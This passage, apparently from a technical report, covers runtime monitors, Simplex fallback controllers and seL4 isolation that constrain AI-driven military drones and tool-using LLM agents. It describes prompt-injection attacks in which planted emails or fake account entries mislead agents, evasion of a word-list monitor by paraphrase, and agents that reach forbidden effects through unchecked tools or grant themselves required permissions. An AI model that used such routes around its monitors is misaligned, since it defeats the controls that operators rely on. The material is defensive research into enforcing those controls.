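Timing rules can fail without reporting an error if the record is badly built. A single call may make several facts true at once, for example by opening a channel and placing a file. If the software logs these facts as successive moments, every time window stretches by the number of facts logged.

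The "text" monitor reads free text, such as the manifest's notes. It labels records that identify casualties, and the other two monitors use these labels to determine what to protect. It also checks new documents for protected details, such as names left in a supposedly sanitised summary. The version in the experiments only matches words against a fixed list, so a writer can evade it by paraphrasing.

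No single formula in the temporal logic used here can express whether a record can reach a forbidden computer through any chain of links in a network of any size. A formula can cover only chains whose length is fixed in advance. This prevents a designer from using one formula and one monitor for every network. The researchers acknowledge that a long formula would be enough for a network of known, limited size, and they do not claim that three is the only possible number of monitors.

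### Taking the worst verdict

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, ordered from best to worst:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

"Presumably" means the judgement rests on a heuristic, here the word list. The combined verdict is the worst of the three, so it is a definite violation if one part is definitely violated, even when the other two are satisfied.

Taking the worst verdict leads to wrongful refusals if every condition counts as a possible violation. For example, a protected flight may lawfully cross the front line, but a "where" monitor that reported every crossing as a violation would ground it. The design therefore treats location as a *guard*, a condition that determines whether the clause applies. If a guard is false, the clause counts as satisfied. If all its guards are true, the verdict is the worst among the remaining parts. Adding a guard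 can never cause a new refusal, but it can remove one that should remain. For example, the front-line guard removes the refusal for a marked aircraft carrying ammunition behind its own lines.

Missing information needs similar care, because in this design a predicate about something that does not exist, such as the location of a record nobody has created yet, evaluates to false. False was the cautious choice for R1, which must be true before the drone may act. But here the predicate describes the violation ("outside the permitted computers"), so false allows the action.

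All the clauses concern the past or the present, so later events never change a verdict. The framework therefore cannot express the requirement that a casualty eventually reach a surgeon, which is a liveness property.

### Trying the action on a copy

Before a call takes effect, the software applies it to a copy of the world model, which holds positions, open channels, permissions and manifests. The monitors evaluate the result, and the software then undoes the change. It carries out the real call only if the policy accepts the verdict. In the medical case, the fourth call moves a marked aircraft with ammunition on its manifest beyond the front line in the copy, so the software refuses the call while the real aircraft is still on its own side. The check covers only what the model contains, so it will miss ammunition that someone loads without changing the manifest.

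Under the default policy, the software refuses definite violations and sends presumptive ones to an operator, while under the strict policy it refuses both. Asking an operator makes sense because the Protocol lets a medical aircraft carry small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded on board and not yet handed in. A manifest that mentions a casualty's rifle rounds may be lawful, but it would probably match the word list. An operator could call the loading crew to check whether this exception applies.

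In the experiments, the default policy apparently refused the medical flight outright. Only one of nine designed attacks got past that policy, and it was a different one, in which the word list alone had identified a casualty record. For the flight, the word list identified the cargo as ammunition. The "when" monitor combined that fact with the marking and returned a definite violation, even though the word list's reading of the text was uncertain. A verdict that depends on a presumptive fact should probably stay presumptive, which would send the flight to a person.

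### Nine designed attacks and their variations

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs for the evacuation agent. They also tested a simple guardrail that checks each call without any record of earlier ones.

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeed | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| Where and when | 56% | 0% |
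| When and text | 44% | 0% |
| Where and text | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, strict policy | 0% | 0% |
| Single-call guardrail | 67% | 33% |

The guardrail wrongly blocked some actions and wrongly allowed others because it could not tell an authorised release of a casualty record from an unauthorised one. The researchers built the guardrail themselves in the style of a published system, so they did not test the published system itself.

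The 78% figure makes the single monitors look weaker than they are, partly because a "where" monitor running alone lacks the text monitor's labels, which show which records are protected. With those labels, the "where" monitor catches four of the nine attacks instead of two. Even with the labels, the "where" and "when" monitors together miss three, including the medical flight, because no label describes what somebody later writes in a manifest.

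The 11% is the one attack that the default policy sent to an operator. Counting it as a success assumes that the operator approves it. If the operator refused, the attack success rate under the default policy would also be 0%. On a node without a link, the result depends on whether the operator must approve the action (in the loop) or can only step in to stop it (on the loop).

Nine attacks are too few to support a claim of zero. When none of n attacks succeeds, the upper end of the 95% interval used here (the Wilson interval) is about

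3.84 / (n + 3.84)

which for n = 9 gives 29.9%. A second set of nine, about supply convoys, produced the same table, but the researchers had designed those attacks as twins of the first nine, so they add little independent evidence.

To get a larger sample, they generated 400 scenarios in each domain, a mix of attacks and harmless runs from seven families. The generator varied details such as distances, the timing of permissions, the wording of documents and the position of irrelevant steps. All three monitors together missed no attack (upper limit 1.8%) and refused no harmless run (upper limit 2.0%). The best pair missed 27.7% of attacks, and single monitors missed between 71.4% and 85.4%. The upper limits apply only to variations on the same seven families, not to attacks that the designers did not think of. The researchers also acknowledge that attacks written with the rules in mind tend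 to make the rules look more effective than they are.

The generator exposed a mistake that the hand-written runs had missed. The software looked up a permission under one name when opening a channel and under another when releasing a record. It therefore refused all 33 harmless runs in which somebody had properly authorised the channel first. The researchers fixed the mistake.

They also ran the timing rules on MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, which found violations at the same six of 32 moments as their own code. A second program, DejaVu, found five of the six. Its basic form cannot express time limits, so it missed the launch in which only the deadline had passed. The "where" and "text" monitors have had no comparable check.

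The checks add little delay. A check took 5.2 microseconds on average on a current desktop-class processor, and 99% of checks finished within 13.3 microseconds. The surveillance drone in the running example flies about a quarter of a millimetre in 5 microseconds, and it would fly about 3 cm during the same check on a processor a hundred times slower. These times exclude any network delay and the time the AI model takes to choose an action.

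### What enforcement costs a mission

Software that blocks every action would also prevent every violation, so the researchers also measured how often missions succeeded. In 400 simulated missions, a planner had to get an urgent casualty's record to a treating facility quickly. The planner was an ordinary program that did not know the rules on sharing records. When the software refused an action, the planner used the stated reason to revise its plan, trying another facility if the problem was the place and seeking the missing permission if the problem was timing. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a related monitor that gives more direct help by naming the step that must come first.

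Without enforcement, the planner delivered all 400 records but broke the rules in 308 missions (77%). With enforcement, it delivered 340 records (85%) and broke the rules in no missions (upper limit 1.0%). The software also refused at least one call in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted way to deliver in 248 of these and abandoned the other 60. In the 248, enforcement added a median of two calls and one round of planning.

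Those 60 missions are the missing 15%. No permitted facility was within reach in any of them, so the only way to deliver the record was to send it somewhere it was not allowed to go. A cleverer planner could not have done better within the rules, and a monitor that let more deliveries through would have been letting violations through. (There were 79 missions without a permitted route. In the other 19 the record presumably contained nothing protected, so the rule did not apply.)

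The 15% figure also depends on how often the simulation left the planner without a lawful option, a rate the researchers chose. A force with wider sharing agreements would lose fewer deliveries. The software has no measure of how important each lost delivery is. Many commanders would rather break a rule on medical data than delay treatment for a wounded soldier, and they would need a quick way to grant the missing permission.

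A smaller experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, as the planner in 12 missions per condition. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached the forbidden state in 6 missions without enforcement and in none with it. Without the planted instruction, it reached that state in 1 mission without enforcement and in none with it. Enforcement refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission on the harmless missions and 2.4 on the attacked ones. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, so this is weak evidence about how a stronger one would respond to repeated refusals.

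### Recordings from elsewhere

In a separate study, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an overlapping team (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed public recordings of AI agents at work through MonPoly, using attacks that other people had written. The simplest example of the sequence problem is a pair of recordings in which a banking agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the transactions. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in an email planted by an attacker. The payment call looks ordinary in both, so only the earlier steps distinguish the theft from the legitimate payment.

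The team wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or a change to a device. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection focused on chains of harmless-looking steps. In another collection, AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on one model, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. With that many false alarms, the rules might help a reviewer decide what to look at first, but nobody could use them to block actions.

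Most of the problems came from the recordings. In AgentDojo, a user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so no approval can appear. The rule "No payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, just as a check on single actions would. The recordings also lacked timestamps, so the team could not test rules with time limits. When a recording did contain useful history, the rules improved. A rule that flagged only payments to accounts absent from earlier account data cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, though detection of attacks also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. In a third collection, where agents have to ask customers before changing their bookings or orders, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before the change. R3 likewise needs both a formula and a procedure that gives somebody a chance to approve.

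The history must also be hard to fake. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line, made to look like an account entry, could make an unknown payee seem familiar in 94% of the flagged banking runs. They stopped this particular attack by trusting an account only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made.

When a sequence of actions runs across several nodes, no single node's record is enough to check it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), on swarms of surveillance drones, notes that a mission can break a rule even if every platform in it complies. For example, a commander might allow three shots per day in a district. If two armed vehicles lose contact with each other and each fires twice, each counts only two shots, but the total is four, which exceeds the limit.

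### Coverage depends on the tools

A rule restrains only the tools whose calls pass through its check. When Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around their own rules, they found that a forbidden effect could be produced through unchecked routes and that an agent could grant itself a permission the rules required. They fixed both problems. The monitor now accepts such permissions only from someone other than the agent, and a new test tries a forbidden action with every tool that can place a record and checks that each attempt is refused. The team found these defects after finishing the rest of the evaluation, reran all the experiments, and does not claim to have found every such gap.

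The written rules were adequate, but the software did not apply them to every tool that could produce the effect. For R3, the designer has to list every command that can cause the vehicle to fire, including any meant for gunnery tests or maintenance. If a software update adds another such command, the software may not apply R3 to it, even though the rule's wording is unchanged. Any proof about R3 therefore has to assume that the list is complete.

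## A verified monitor outside the AI model

A proof that a node obeys its rules must be about some program, and the AI model is a poor candidate. Researchers can prove properties of small neural networks, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) notes that the methods do not scale to the large networks in modern vehicles. Designers therefore usually prove properties of the monitor instead.

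### The Simplex architecture

The standard design of this kind is Simplex. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His student Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, change or delete an item. The verified program then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is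 correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the same would be true if a human did the fast sorting.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the correct command. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command leads to. If the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state, the monitor rejects the command. It gives any other command "the benefit of doubt". For the surveillance drone and R1, the steps are:

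1. The AI proposes a steering command.
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be, and which way it would be heading, if it carried out the command.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the drone inside the area from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command, and the fallback controller turns the drone away from the boundary.
5. Once the drone is well inside the area again, the monitor may return control to the AI.

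A command can pass this test even if it is pointless. The AI may fly in zigzags for hours, as long as the fallback could take over at any moment.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

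If the monitor returned control in step 5 as soon as the drone was barely safe, the AI could fly it straight back to the boundary, and control would switch between the two controllers every few seconds. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that this switching can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy they mention is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away.

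They built Simplex around neural networks on two machines, a motorised pendulum that has to stay upright and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the simple controller would always recover. The rover's surroundings were too varied for equations to cover every danger, so they set limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both cases the fallback handled the network's bad outputs. A drone over a battlefield is more like the rover, although R1 alone is simple enough to calculate.

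More recent designs apply the same pattern to larger AI systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the runtime layer in vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. The paper is a research agenda and offers no flight evidence. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe their own company's product, in which many learned components propose actions, a rules engine checks them, and a validated physics program or algorithm makes the final decision. They report using this design to coordinate teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation.

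### How close to the boundary

In step 3 the monitor needs to know how much room a turn takes. An aircraft in a level turn at speed v and bank angle φ flies a circle of radius

r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For the drone's 50 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, this gives 2,500 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 441 m, all of which a head-on approach to the boundary uses up.

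Two smaller distances must be added to the 441 m. If 0.6 seconds pass between the position measurement and the start of the turn, the drone covers another 30 m. If the measured position can be wrong by 10 m, the drone may be 10 m closer to the boundary than the monitor calculates. The monitor must therefore act at least 441 + 30 + 10 = 481 m from the boundary. This assumes still air and neglects the time the drone takes to roll into the bank, each second of which would add up to 50 m.

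The 481 m applies to a drone that meets the boundary head-on. At a shallower angle α, the turn uses only r × (1 − cos α), and the drone moves less distance toward the boundary during the delay.

| Angle between track and boundary | Turn | Delay | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 441 m | 30 m | 10 m | 481 m |
| 60° | 221 m | 26 m | 10 m | 257 m |
| 30° | 59 m | 15 m | 10 m | 84 m |

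A simple monitor could turn the drone back 481 m from the boundary, whatever its heading. That would close off a strip around the whole edge of the 20 km by 10 km area, about 28 km², or 14% of it. A monitor that takes the heading into account lets the drone fly along the boundary and look over it, but has a longer formula to verify.

The margin also depends on how sharply the fallback may turn. At 45 degrees of bank, the turn radius falls to 255 m, but the wings must carry 1.41 times the drone's weight instead of 1.15 times. Speed matters more, because the radius grows with the square of the speed. At 60 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is 636 m.

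### Keeping the AI away from the monitor

The monitor helps only if the AI's software cannot interfere with it. If the two share memory, a bug in the AI's software could overwrite the coordinates of the assigned area, and the monitor would then enforce the wrong area even though its own code has no error. An attacker who had broken into the AI's software could change the coordinates deliberately. The AI's software could also take so much processor time that the monitor runs late, or it could send commands directly to the motors. Sha covers these cases by requiring designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, that the simple software runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for.

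The AI's software makes the monitor harder to isolate than ordinary flight software would. Nesti and colleagues note that neural networks usually run on Linux with large third-party libraries, which give attackers many ways in, and that the networks' response times vary widely on graphics processors. Putting the monitor on a separate computer solves much of this but adds size, weight and power consumption. Sha suggests putting the trusted part in a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. Nesti and colleagues kept a single computer and divided it with a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems side by side and controls which memory and devices each can use. The AI ran in one part, and the monitor, fallback controller, sensors and motors belonged to the other.

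That arrangement relies on the hypervisor, and a bug there may break the separation between the two parts. The best-known solution is seL4, a kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code. A kernel is the innermost program of an operating system and controls access to memory and the processor. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which describes seL4 and its use on aircraft, the kernel's developers used a machine-checked proof to show that the code does only what its specification allows.

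Under seL4, a program can reach a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a *capability*, a reference combined with specific rights, such as the right to read. Two further proofs show that no program gains more authority than the access policy gives it, and that no program can modify data unless the policy allows it. So if the policy gives the AI no right to write to the monitor's memory or to the motors, the AI never gets that right, whatever code it runs. The developers also calculated the longest time the kernel's own operations can take, which a designer needs in order to show that the monitor runs on time.

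DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and the camera and passes commands to a separate flight computer. They first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They rewrote the most important parts, including the encryption and the handling of ground commands, as small programs running directly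 on seL4. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine, and the engineers expected it to have weaknesses. *SMACCM*, the project log of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, records a successful flight in July 2015 with the kernel running the mission computer.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight after it took off from Mesa, Arizona. The team had all the code and documentation and full control of the camera's virtual machine. A USB stick plugged in during maintenance also introduced a virus. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. DARPA (2025) adds that the two test pilots on board could not tell any difference in how it flew.

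This is good evidence for isolation, because the test began with the attacker already inside. The mission computer also had the structure that a monitor needs. On the programme's smaller quadcopter, which had the same structure, the ground link and the camera software could reach the flight computer only through a single trusted program. On the surveillance drone, the monitor would take the place of that program, and the AI would take the place of the camera software.

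But HACMS did not test a rule such as R1. Its trusted program checked that a command came from the ground station, so an authentic command to leave the assigned area would have passed. The compromised camera software could still send false data to the mission software, which had to check that data. The drone's monitor would have the same weakness if it got the drone's position from the AI's part of the computer. The design did not address jamming. The formal proofs also did not cover the whole system, since the argument from the kernel's properties to the helicopter's security was informal.

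This takes less work than it once did. HACMS rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, by DARPA's count, but an AI supplier would not have to rewrite its model. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing autonomy software in a virtual machine on seL4, using real hardware connected to a simulated aircraft.

### Rules that leave no permitted action

With the monitor isolated, designers still have to prove that the rules always leave the node at least one permitted action, that the monitor's code computes the conditions as written, and that the aircraft with its monitor stays within the bound. Each proof needs a different method and can succeed while the others fail.

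Rules that are sensible on their own can conflict. Many drones have a rule like "return home on link loss", and most missions have one like "do not cross this zone". Suppose the zone is R2's 1 km circle around the clinic at (12, 4), home is at (2, 4), the drone is at (15, 4), and "return home" means flying straight back. When the link fails, the first rule allows only the flight home, but the second forbids it because the route passes over the clinic. R4 conflicts with R2 in the same way when the lease expires.

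Designers can search for such states with a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Z3 is a well-known example, and Grosvenor and colleagues use a solver of this type to check constraints on actions. To look for conflicts, let A be the list of actions available to the node, including every fallback action. The designer asks the solver for a state s such that

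for every a in A: some rule forbids a in s

If the solver proves that no such state exists, the rules never forbid everything. If one exists, the solver can return it with specific values, such as "drone at (15, 4), link down", so the designer can see what went wrong. Testing might miss this state because a test pilot would have to lose the link while the clinic was between the drone and home.

In this case, routing the return flight around the circle instead of through it lengthens the flight from 13 km to about 13.2 km and adds about four seconds. The designer then runs the solver again, because the repair may fail elsewhere. For example, if several protected sites lie in a row across the area, their circles could block the way across, and R1 forbids flying around the outside.

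A solver would find another conflict that is easier to overlook. Suppose headquarters adds a field hospital to the list while the drone is 500 m away from it. Wherever the drone flies in the next second, it will still be within 1 km, so R2 forbids every action, including leaving. The rule needs an exception for actions that increase the distance. Giving one rule priority over another also resolves a conflict, but somebody has to decide, preferably before deployment, whether the drone should fly over a clinic or stay out with no link.

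The result covers only the listed actions and the rules as written. It also covers only one moment at a time, so a drone may have a permitted action now that leads to a state where it has none.

### Code that computes the stated condition

Engineers usually write a monitor in a notation that people can review, and a compiler translates it into code for the aircraft. This translation can introduce errors even when the original rule is correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the translation. It works with Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers.

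A Copilot monitor reads streams of values, such as the drone's position at each clock tick, and computes true or false from them. When the result is true, it calls a *trigger*, a function that the aircraft's own software supplies. For R1, the trigger would start the turn. The compiler translates the monitor into a short C program that stores the few past values it needs and updates them at every tick.

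CopilotVerifier does not try to prove that the compiler is always right, which has taken other projects many years. It proves each translation separately after the compiler has produced it. The proof has three parts:

- the Copilot monitor and the C program start with the same stored values;
- if they hold the same values before a tick and receive the same input, they hold the same values after it;
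- at each tick they call the same triggers with the same numbers.

Together these show that the two programs behave identically for as long as they run. The tool breaks each part into small formulas and passes them to a solver. A thermostat that averages the last five temperatures needs five formulas for the start and 44 for the tick, 30 of which only check that the program never reads outside its stored values.

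The tool found mistakes in Copilot's compiler. One was in a function that returns the sign of a number. For zero, the language defined the answer as 0, but the C code returned 1. A monitor that used this function to decide which side of a line the drone was on would have given the wrong answer when the drone was exactly on the line. The developers have since fixed this and the other errors the tool found.

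NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors that went through this check. They watched a drone's software for dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal, and raised an alert before the change happened. The team supported the flights with the proof for the C code and randomised tests showing that the monitors did not crash and used limited time and memory. The monitors only issued warnings, so the flights support the checking method but provide little evidence about fallbacks.

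For R1, CopilotVerifier proves that the monitor calls the function that starts the turn, but the proof does not cover the function itself. For arithmetic on decimal fractions, the tool by default checks that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, without analysing the rounding. For positions within 20 km, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 2 mm apart, so a slightly larger margin would cover the rounding in a simple boundary check.

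Scott and colleagues call this kind of proof verification and distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether the monitor enforces what people intended. The reversed proportionality test that Zurek and colleagues printed would pass CopilotVerifier.

### An aircraft that stays inside the area

The remaining proof concerns the physical aircraft, because the monitor may compute its condition correctly and still turn the drone too late. To rule this out, designers need a *model*, meaning equations for how the drone moves, with limits on its speed, bank angle, delay and position error. They then prove that no motion the model allows takes the drone out of the area.

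*Reachability analysis* calculates whether the drone could cross the boundary. It starts with a set of possible states, computes a larger set guaranteed to contain every state the drone could reach in the next step, and repeats. If none of these sets extends beyond the boundary, the drone cannot cross it under the model. The method can easily handle ranges of speed and bank angle. If the speed may be anything from 49 to 51 m/s and the bank anything from 28 to 32 degrees, the widest turn has a radius of 499 m, and the head-on margin grows from 481 m to about 539 m.

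Nesti and colleagues note that reachability analysis can require more memory and processing power than is available on board, and that it becomes impractical when a system has many variables. Designers can run it before the flight and store the result, but some systems also run it during operation. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables and uses reachability analysis as it moves to account for uncertainty about its surroundings.

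*Theorem proving* works with formulas instead of numbers. A person finds a condition that stays true at every step, and a program called a proof assistant checks the argument. This is worth doing for R1, for example, because the obvious rule, "turn back 481 m from any boundary", is wrong.

The problem arises at the corners. Suppose the drone flies north-east, straight at the north-east corner, and starts to turn right when it is 481 m from both the north and the east boundary. It stays clear of the north boundary, but it must turn through 135 degrees before it heads south. By then the turn alone has carried it 1.71 × 441, or about 753 m, to the east and out of the area. Turning left takes it across the north boundary instead. With the delay and the position error included, the drone needs about 785 m of room on one of the two sides.

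A better condition uses the whole turning circle. At any moment the drone can start to circle left or right with a radius of 441 m. Require that at least one of these two circles, with 10 m added for the position error, lies entirely inside the area. For a circle with its centre at (cx, cy), in kilometres, that is

0.452 ≤ cx ≤ 19.548 and 0.452 ≤ cy ≤ 9.548

To allow for the delay, the monitor applies the test to the position and heading that the drone will have by the time a new command takes effect. The proof then goes as follows:

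- When the AI first gets control, at least one circle fits.
- The monitor passes on a command only if at least one circle will still fit after the drone has carried it out.
- If the command fails that test, the drone flies a circle that does fit. It stays on that circle, so the same circle fits at every later check.
- At every moment, therefore, the drone is on the edge of a circle that lies inside the area, and so is the drone.

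The argument holds whether the AI is highly capable, broken or under enemy control. It assumes that the drone follows the model of its flight, including still air and an instant roll into the turn. The condition gives the familiar 481 m for a drone flying straight at a single boundary and 785 m for one flying at the corner.

The circle also deals with dead ends, which are states with no safe action. Bansal and colleagues assume in their proof that a safe action always exists and always leads to a state where another one exists. The circle establishes this for a single rule and a simple shape. With R2 added, the circle also has to stay 1 km from every listed site, and the designer has to prove again that the assumption holds.

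### Letting the monitor use the AI's outputs

A monitor that relies only on simple methods tends to be cautious. Bansal and colleagues work with a self-driving car whose monitor uses a laser scanner and plain geometry to detect obstacles. It reliably finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance, but it cannot tell which lane the obstacle is in. The car therefore brakes for vehicles parked in the next lane. The AI detects lanes, but safety standards prohibit the monitor from using unverified outputs of this kind.

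They derive a condition for relaxing that ban. It uses a diagram of the software in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread along it. The monitor covers one AI function, here the obstacle detector. It may use the output of another AI function if no chain of arrows connects that function with the obstacle detector in either direction. In their design, lane detection meets this condition, but a program that cleans up the images before obstacle detection does not, because a fault there could cause both the AI and the monitor to fail at once.

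Their guarantee is that a failure of obstacle detection alone still cannot cause a collision. If lane detection fails as well, the design is riskier than a monitor that ignores the AI. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a system failure by itself, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle that nothing corrects, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. With both faults present, the chance of failure is

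- f₁ with the cautious monitor;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the monitor that uses the AI's lanes;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor.

If all three probabilities are one half, these come to 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The theorem does not establish how often both faults occur together. In the test car, a single neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so one bad scene could plausibly cause errors in both.

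The tests took place in a driving simulator, with ten runs per setup. The obstacles were stationary, and the researchers had made the AI unable to detect them. When an obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run without a monitor and stopped in every run with either monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run out of ten with the cautious monitor and in seven with the monitor that used the AI's lanes.

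When the monitor rejects an action, it also sends the constraint that the action broke back to the AI and requests a new action. It takes over only if the new action fails too. In a separate simulator, cars with this feature finished 29 of 39 runs. The feature worked when the planner changed lanes early enough. The surveillance drone travels 50 m for every second it waits for a new plan, so the monitor would have to start requesting one well before the last safe moment to turn.

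When the enemy jams GPS, an AI can estimate the drone's position by comparing camera images with a map. The condition forbids the monitor from using that estimate to check a route if the AI's route planner also uses it, since a 2 km error would affect the plan and the check in the same way. Using AI outputs to add refusals is less dangerous. If a detector finds a red cross on the roof of a building that is missing from the list, the monitor can treat the building as protected for now. A false detection takes away some of the node's permitted actions, and the designer only has to make sure that it can't take away the last one.

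### Fallbacks in the air and on the ground

A ground vehicle has the simplest fallback, which is to stop. At 15 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 m to brake, plus 9 m for a delay of 0.6 seconds and 10 m for the position error, or about 42 m in total, compared with the drone's 481 m. Once stopped, the vehicle can stay there without any further decisions, so the proof is easy. Bansal and colleagues use braking as the fallback.

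A stopped car on a public road is usually a nuisance. In a war, a vehicle that stops in the open is an easy target, and the rule exposes any crew to fire. A vehicle that stops on a narrow road can also trap the convoy behind it. R1 still holds in these cases, and so does any proof about it, because neither covers enemy fire.

A fallback that drives to the nearest cover would be no more trustworthy than the AI it replaces, because finding cover and a clear path to it requires the kind of perception that nobody has verified. For a crewed vehicle, it is more practical to hand the controls to the driver and stop only if the driver doesn't take them. Enforcing R3 doesn't require this compromise over movement, because the vehicle can keep driving without firing.

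Circling keeps the drone inside the area, but a drone that repeats the same circle about every 55 seconds is easy to track and shoot down. Circling also burns fuel. The flight home from the far side of the clinic in the example above takes almost four and a half minutes, so the drone has to leave the circle while it still has enough fuel for that flight and a reserve. The proof about R1 doesn't cover fuel, so it would still be valid for a drone that circled until its tank was empty.

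The surveillance drone needs a route home that is safe without help from the AI. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting mines, where there is no GPS and the signal can fail, that retraces its path when something goes wrong. If the surveillance drone did the same, it would also avoid most conflicts with R2, since a path that kept clear of every listed site on the way out will also do so on the way back unless the list has changed. However, an enemy that watched the drone fly out could wait along the same path for it to return.

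## What a proof leaves open

Suppose the supplier of the drone and the vehicle has finished all three kinds of proof, for the rules, the code and the aircraft in motion. The supplier tells the commander that the node is verified, so it will obey the commander's rules. That claim needs five premises:

1. The formula says what the commander meant.
2. The inputs to the predicate are true.
3. The model of the world holds.
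4. Every route to the action passes the monitor.
5. The trusted base works.

The *trusted base* is the hardware, software and keys that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The proofs establish only that the node never violates the formulas if premises 2 to 5 are true. Premise 1 connects the formulas with the commander's orders. Engineers can prove parts of premises 4 and 5 separately, as seL4's developers did for the separation between programs. Premises 1 to 3 depend on what a person intended and on facts about the world, so somebody has to check them by other means.

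### One authorisation, two shots

An authorisation covers one named action, such as a single shot, but the formula for R3 doesn't enforce that limit:

fire(t) → ◆≤W authorise(t)

This formula allows a shot at target t if somebody authorised one within the last W, even if the vehicle has already fired. If W is 60 seconds and the gun can fire every six seconds, the vehicle can fire ten times on one approval, and the monitor will correctly evaluate the formula as true each time. To limit each authorisation to one shot, the designer has to add a condition that the vehicle has not fired at t since the authorisation.

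The gaps a proof leaves can matter even when the AI isn't malicious. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a software copilot for a simulated air taxi and found that it repeated operations because its commands took a moment to take effect. They fixed this by storing each command and blocking repeats until it had taken effect. Lecture notes from MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, use a similar case, whether a specification guarantees that something happens at most once, to show how a specification can guarantee too little or too much.

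Misplaced parentheses can also change a rule's meaning, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found such an error in their requirement for choosing a position sensor. Suppose an order reads "fire only if the commander or the deputy has approved and the target is clear of every listed site". Most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so without parentheses the code would allow a shot if the commander has approved, or if the deputy has approved and the target is clear. A shot that the commander approved would pass even if the target were 200 m from a clinic, and a verified translation into machine code would preserve the mistake.

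Another of their errors, an incorrectly declared variable, caused the verification tool to prove every property that should have failed. A simple precaution is to give the tool a few plainly false statements, such as "the drone never leaves the ground", and check that it rejects them.

### A detector that is usually right

Suppose the commander adds a rule that the vehicle may fire only at objects its detector has flagged as military. The area contains 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military. The detector finds 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

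- 0.95 × 20 = 19 military objects flagged
- 0.02 × 980 = 19.6, or about 20, civilian objects flagged

The vehicle can obey the rule every time it fires even when about half the detector's flags are wrong, because the predicate tests only whether the detector raised a flag. It doesn't test whether the object is military, which is what the commander cares about.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many military objects are present. If m is the military share of all objects, d the share of those that the detector finds, and f the share of civilian objects that it wrongly flags, then

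share of flags that are correct = d × m / (d × m + f × (1 − m))

| Military objects per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

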